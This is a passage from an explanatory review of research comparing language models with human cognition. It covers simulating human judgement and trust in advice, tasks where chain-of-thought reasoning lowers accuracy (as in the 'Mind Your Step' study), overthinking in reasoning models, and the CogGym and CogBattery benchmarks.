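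I think both papers can be right, provided that "fundamentally" refers to models as companies release them. Liu and colleagues note that other researchers trained a language model on choices13k and predicted people's choices about as well as specialised machine-learning models do. The tasks also differ. Hewitt's experiments measured the difference between two groups, and a model that makes both groups too rational by the same amount can still predict that difference correctly. This would not help a researcher who is studying irrational choices themselves. For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulation only for pilot and exploratory studies, where mistakes do less harm.

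One remedy Liu and colleagues suggest is to ask a model to predict what people will do as an expert would, instead of playing the part of a person. This made little difference for the gambles, where GPT-4o's correlation with people's choices was 0.61 either way.

A more promising approach is to tell the model how people depart from rationality. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models judge criminal cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, as the evidence came in. By default, the larger models roughly followed Bayes' rule, but the order of the evidence affected their verdicts when it should not have. The researchers then gave the models equations describing less rational judges. One equation raises the prior belief and the strength of the evidence to separate powers, so a judge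 can overreact to new evidence or give too little weight to what they already believed.

Large models could follow these equations, but small ones often failed. When the equations were fitted to real verdicts, the stronger models matched those verdicts about 4.7 to 9.1% better than when they played a described character. Part of this gain may come from the fitting, which gave the equation prompts information about how each judge had ruled. Cheng and colleagues still show that a model can simulate behaviour that departs from its default assumptions.

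### Learning from people with something to gain

Expecting people to pursue their own interests is useful when one of them is selling something. In the motives study, Wu and colleagues tested whether models discount such advice, using a rational model that Kerem Oktar, one of the paper's joint first authors, had developed with Sumers and Griffiths. The speaker in this model tries to maximise

b × listener's payoff + (1 − b) × speaker's payoff

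where b is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (altruistic). The listener works backwards from the recommendation, as in the sweets task, to judge how good the product is.

Suppose a credit card is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2 to the listener, who will sign up if the speaker recommends it. The speaker uses the noisy rule, with β set to 1, to choose between recommending the card and saying nothing. If a friend with a b of 0.5 recommends the card and earns nothing for it, the probability that the card is good rises from 50% to 73%. If the friend earns a bonus worth 3, the probability rises only to 60%, because the friend might well have recommended a bad card too. If the speaker is completely selfish, a recommendation leaves the probability at 50%.

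Wu and colleagues first checked whether models distinguish advice from information that nobody meant to share. In the circle-counting task, a player saw either the other player's advice, which might be dishonest, or that player's real answer, obtained by spying. Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards the spied answer than towards the advice. But people moved about a third of the way in either case, while the models usually moved more than 60% of the way when they reasoned in writing.

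The next test covered recommendations for a credit card, a medicine and a house. The speakers ranged from strangers to romantic partners and mothers, and each could earn one of four rewards. The language models rated the product, how much the speaker cared about the buyer, and how much the reward would matter to the speaker. For the four large language models without built-in reasoning, the product ratings had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with the rational model and 0.92 to 0.94 with people's ratings. The rational model started from each language model's own ratings of the speakers, so the correlation with it measures how consistent those ratings were with the product ratings. A language model that trusted the wrong people could still score well.

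Models trained to reason did worse, with correlations with the rational model of 0.71 for o1, 0.72 for o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the prompt cast it as the buyer but −0.14 when it was advising a user. Reasoning may not be the cause, since chain-of-thought prompting made no significant difference to the other models.

Finally, the researchers took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand names. In the advertising study the language model had a sponsor, but here it judged someone else's sponsored message. The correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Telling the language models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations for all twelve combinations of model and prompt, eight of them significantly, but the highest reached only 0.31. With this instruction, the language models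 were generally more consistent on short transcripts than on long ones, which suggests that the extra material distracted them.

The correlations may also be low because trust and incentives varied less in the videos than in the controlled test. The test compared a mother with a stranger and a $1,000 reward with none, whereas every YouTuber was a stranger paid by a sponsor. Other details would therefore have more influence on the ratings. Some of these, such as how much the YouTuber seems to know about the product, are reasonable grounds for trusting a recommendation, but the rational model leaves them out.

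## When do results about people carry over to language models?

Critics have several reasons to doubt that an experiment designed for people measures the same thing in a language model. One is that models have no bodies or social lives. In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that people learn language by acting in a world they share with other speakers, whereas a language model generates likely continuations of text. He therefore warned against casually saying that these systems "believe" or "know" things. Psychologists need such words to explain what their experiments measure.

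A model may also give human-like answers through a different process from the one people use. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) points out that psychologists design experiments to separate rival theories, so a few comparisons between conditions often matter more than the rest. A model can match people closely on average and still differ from them on those comparisons.

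The classic experiments are in textbooks, so models have probably been trained on descriptions of them. A model given a famous question about gambles could recall how people answered it. New materials reduce this risk. For *Mind Your Step*, a study of when written reasoning makes models perform worse, Liu and colleagues generated new letter strings, faces and lists. Training on descriptions of an experiment is also unlikely to make a model worse at the task, which is the effect they were looking for.

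The wording of a prompt can also distort comparisons between people and models. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), Andrew Lampinen re-examined a finding that models were worse than people at following clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions and training, but the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people had. Such details can also make a model look more human than it is. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that tends to answer "yes" whatever the question.

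*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which Liu co-authored, makes some of these criticisms too. It argues that tests of human-like ability often rely on "correct" answers that nobody has checked with people, leave out disagreement among people, and use tasks too simplified to resemble real situations.

*Mind Your Step* avoids part of this dispute because it does not claim that models and people think alike. Liu and colleagues use human failures as a guide to where written reasoning might hurt a model, which can be useful even if human and model failures have different causes.

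### A rule for predicting shared failures

The first version of the paper gave two conditions for expecting written reasoning to hurt a model: deliberation hurts people on the same task, and the constraint responsible also applies to the model. The published version calls the approach a heuristic and mentions the two conditions only as a strategy for future research. Under the second condition, some of the critics' points become predictions. For example, if people fail at a task because of their limited memory, a model that can reread everything in its prompt should avoid the failure.

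Language could plausibly constrain both people and models. In a 1990 experiment by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, participants watched a video of a bank robbery and spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task. Some then wrote a description of the robber's face for five minutes, while others did something else. When they tried to pick the robber from eight similar faces, 38% of those who had written a description succeeded, compared with 64% of the others, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing.

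*Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* describes two possible explanations for why describing a face can make it harder to recognise. The description may be a poor copy of the face that competes with the visual memory, or writing it may shift attention from the whole face to separate details. People recognise faces largely by how the features are arranged, which is hard to put into words. Chain-of-thought reasoning also consists of words, so it could lose the same information or distract the model from it.

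### Six tasks

Liu and colleagues chose six kinds of task on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they deliberate. They expected the same of language models on the first three tasks in the table but thought it less likely on the others. The scores are for GPT-4o.

| Task | Answering directly | With chain-of-thought | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammars | 87.5% | 64.4% | 50% |
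| Face recognition | 64.0% | 51.2% | 20% |
| Labels with exceptions | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes | n/a |
| Logical inconsistency (largest dataset) | 53.2% | 93.9% | 50% |
| Tilting cups | 38% | 40% | 25% |
| Choosing apartments (closest choices) | 47% | 45% | 25% |

An artificial grammar is a network of points joined by arrows, each marked with a letter. Following the arrows from start to finish spells out a string. A simple grammar might produce AC, ABC and ABBC, but not ABAC. The models received 15 strings from a grammar and judged whether a new string followed the same rules. The 4,400 questions came from 100 grammars. The invalid strings differed from valid ones by a single letter.

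People can often do this without being able to say how. Some studies, though not all, have found that telling them to look for rules makes them worse at it. Liu and colleagues suggest that putting the pattern into words pushes people to find a definite rule. GPT-4o did something similar in its written reasoning. In one case, it stated that all the examples had seven letters, when several had five or six, and then rejected a valid string for having six.

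Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy in seven of the eight models that the researchers tested with and without it. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose accuracy rose from 65.9% to 67.7%. The researchers note that the older Claude 3 Opus beat both scores when it answered directly (70.7%), but this doesn't explain why reasoning didn't lower Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy.

In the face task, models saw a picture of a person and picked which of five other pictures showed the same person. All the faces in a problem shared the same race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so a basic description would fit all of them. Reasoning lowered the scores of all six models, five of them significantly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97.8% to 94.8%, and Claude 3 Opus fell from 44.0% to 29.6%. Two of the six were below chance even when they answered directly, so their results are weak evidence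 about face recognition.

In the third task, the models had to learn which of two classes each of ten vehicles belonged to. A description such as "drives on glaciers" or "used on safaris" pointed to the right class 80% of the time, and each vehicle also had a unique number plate. The models went through the list up to 15 times, with feedback after every answer. From the second pass onwards, the prompt already contained the right answer next to the same number plate, so a model could look it up. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually labelled every vehicle correctly by the second or third pass. With written reasoning, it did better on the first pass, when a general rule is useful. It then stayed at about eight out of ten because, like people who explain their answers, it kept applying the rule to the exceptions.

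The researchers removed this failure by telling GPT-4o to focus on the number plate and check for earlier matches. It then labelled every vehicle correctly on the second pass in all 15 trials, with or without written reasoning, so its preference for general rules was only a default. Instructions helped less on the grammar task. Telling GPT-4o to look for pairs of adjacent letters, a good strategy, raised its accuracy with written reasoning only to 68.4%.

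In the logic task, models judged whether two statements could both be true, such as "If A then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B". People get worse at spotting the contradiction if they first explain how both statements could be true. But the participants in that study had no training in logic, while language models are trained on a lot of text about it. Written reasoning greatly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, though GPT-4o had little room to get worse because it was close to chance when it answered directly. On the largest dataset, written reasoning lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 73.2% to 68.2% and Claude 3 Opus's from 62.7% to 58.8%.

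In the cup task, models saw a picture of a glass of water and an empty glass of a different shape. They chose how full the second glass should be for both to start pouring at the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words. Models have no experience of moving a body, so they don't have this advantage and can't lose it by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words did not significantly change the accuracy of any of the five models, though 100 problems are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

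In the original apartment study, participants saw 48 statements about four apartments, each for four seconds. Those who then worked on a distracting task chose better than those who deliberated. The models could reread all 320 statements in their version, which made the problem closer to adding up scores. Reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 10 to 14 percentage points, depending on how close the choices were. It sharply lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy, because that model often gave no answer after reasoning.

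### Does the rule predict the results?

The paper's abstract reports a drop of up to 36.3 percentage points. This is the gap between GPT-4o answering directly (94.0%) and o1-preview (57.7%) on 440 of the grammar questions. The two models may differ in more than their reasoning, but GPT-4o's accuracy also fell from 94.0% to 62.5% on 440 questions when it used chain-of-thought, so most of the drop remains when the model is the same.

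The published paper is also more cautious about the last three tasks. The first version said that written reasoning maintained or improved models' performance on them. The published version calls the results mixed, which better describes the numbers for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus.

To show that human failures are a useful guide to when chain-of-thought lowers accuracy, Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and chain-of-thought, collected by Zayne Sprague and colleagues. They drew 50 of the earlier results at random, 100,000 times. None of the draws had as large an average drop in accuracy as their results, and only 11 had at least as many drops. These figures understate the uncertainty, because the 50 results come from just six tasks and many share a model.

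The test also pools all six tasks, so it is relevant only to the first condition. The paper's tables allow a rough check of the second. Written reasoning made performance worse in 17 of 18 comparisons on the three tasks where the researchers expected harm, and in 13 of 32 on the other three. This clear difference supports the second condition only if the researchers divided the tasks before they saw the results, and they do not report registering the division in advance.

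Advance registration matters here because someone could argue for a different division of the tasks. In the face task, for example, witnesses to the robbery had to rely on memory, while the models could look at the original picture the whole time. Liu and colleagues use this kind of access to explain why reasoning did not generally hurt models in the apartment task. If reasoning had not hurt models in the face task either, the researchers could have given the same explanation.

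A stricter test would be to name the constraint in advance and then remove it. One follow-up experiment comes close to this. The researchers gave GPT-4o 100 face problems in which the five people fitted different descriptions, so words should have been enough to tell them apart. If the limits of language caused the original drop in accuracy, reasoning should have done less harm on these problems. But accuracy fell from 61% without reasoning to 32% with it, more than twice the original drop in percentage points. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect is general, but it also casts doubt on verbal overshadowing as the explanation. However, the new problems may not have been easier for GPT-4o, since its direct answers were no more accurate than before.

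### Do people really fail at these tasks?

The first condition depends on the human experiments being right. The evidence for verbal overshadowing is good. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the robbery experiment in many laboratories under a plan agreed in advance. In 22 laboratories that followed the original order, participants who wrote a description just before the line-up were 16 percentage points less likely to identify the robber than those who did not. The effect went in the same direction in every laboratory. When participants wrote the description straight after the video and then waited 20 minutes, the difference across 31 laboratories was only 4 points.

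Chain-of-thought reasoning comes immediately before the answer, so it resembles the order with the larger effect. But the human effect may partly reflect caution. Among participants who failed to identify the robber, those who had written a description were more likely to say that the robber wasn't there and less likely to pick the wrong person. The models' task had no option to say that the target was absent, so this kind of caution can't explain their drop.

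The evidence for the apartment effect is much weaker. In *On making the right choice* (2015), Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues tested 399 people under the conditions that supporters of the effect considered most favourable. Each person chose once after deliberating and once after a word puzzle, and people chose no better after the puzzle. The researchers also reviewed earlier experiments and found that the positive results came from small studies. Ap Dijksterhuis, who first reported the effect, told Scientific American that the review left out some experiments and would otherwise have reached a different conclusion.

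If the effect isn't real, the apartment task did not meet the first condition. Memory then isn't needed to explain the models' success, and that success doesn't support the second condition. Without this task, the count for the tasks where the researchers did not expect harm becomes 8 of 20, still well below 17 of 18.

### Overthinking in newer models

*Mind Your Step* tested models from 2024. Many newer models reason by default, so researchers now also ask how long a model should reason. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

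Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, studied the fall by making models answer after each step of reasoning. They call it harmful overthinking when a model reaches the right answer at some step but finishes with a wrong one. On MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, the open model R1-VL scored 26.2% without reasoning and 52.8% with its usual reasoning. It would have scored 68.5% if it had stopped the first time it had the right answer.

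Stopping a model at that point would require already knowing the answer. The 68.5% may also include some lucky guesses, since a model that keeps changing its answer is likely to reach the right one eventually. But guessing is probably not the main cause, because harmful overthinking was more common on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guesses succeed more often. Standard methods for ending the reasoning early saved effort but did not prevent the harmful cases, most of which involved faulty logic or misreading the picture.

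These failures occurred on ordinary maths and diagram questions, where deliberation would normally help people, so the two-condition rule would miss them. Liu and colleagues do not expect their approach to find every case, and the newer results suggest that it misses an important kind, in which reasoning helps overall but turns some right answers wrong.

The topic of a question doesn't reliably predict whether more reasoning will help, either. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), models made more errors on questions about what other people think when they reasoned longer. Harder questions may prompt longer reasoning, but limiting its length reduced the errors, so the reasoning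 itself probably caused some of them.

### Larger collections of experiments

Two projects from 2026 try to make comparisons between people and models fairer. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose many authors include Liu and Griffiths, contains 258 experiments from 100 published papers. The researchers wrote each experiment in a standard format that generates a web page for human participants and a prompt for models, so people and models get nearly the same instructions and response options. They also repeated 15 of the experiments with new participants to check the original data.

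The measure of fit was the squared correlation between people's average answers and a model's. On text experiments, the best of 50 models reached 0.59, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. The experiments come from published papers, so models may have seen some of them, but any results they memorised were not enough to close this gap. Every model received the same prompts, which makes the comparison between models fair but doesn't show how much different wording would change the answers.

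In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 54 open-weight models on 13 tasks and listed what they had changed in each task. In the memory tasks, for instance, the material stays visible to the model, so the researchers do not treat the scores as a measure of memory capacity. They compared errors as well as overall effects.

In one task, people and models saw a series of letters and said whether each matched the letter two places back. Both wrongly said "match" more often when the letter was a lure, meaning one chosen to be confusing. But the models also said "match" to 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. A researcher who looked only at the effect of lures would miss this difference and conclude that models behave like people.

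Hou and colleagues then checked whether psychologists' categories, such as working memory and social reasoning, helped predict how a new family of models would score. The categories did no better than random groups of the same size. A task that measures working memory in people may therefore measure something else in a language model.
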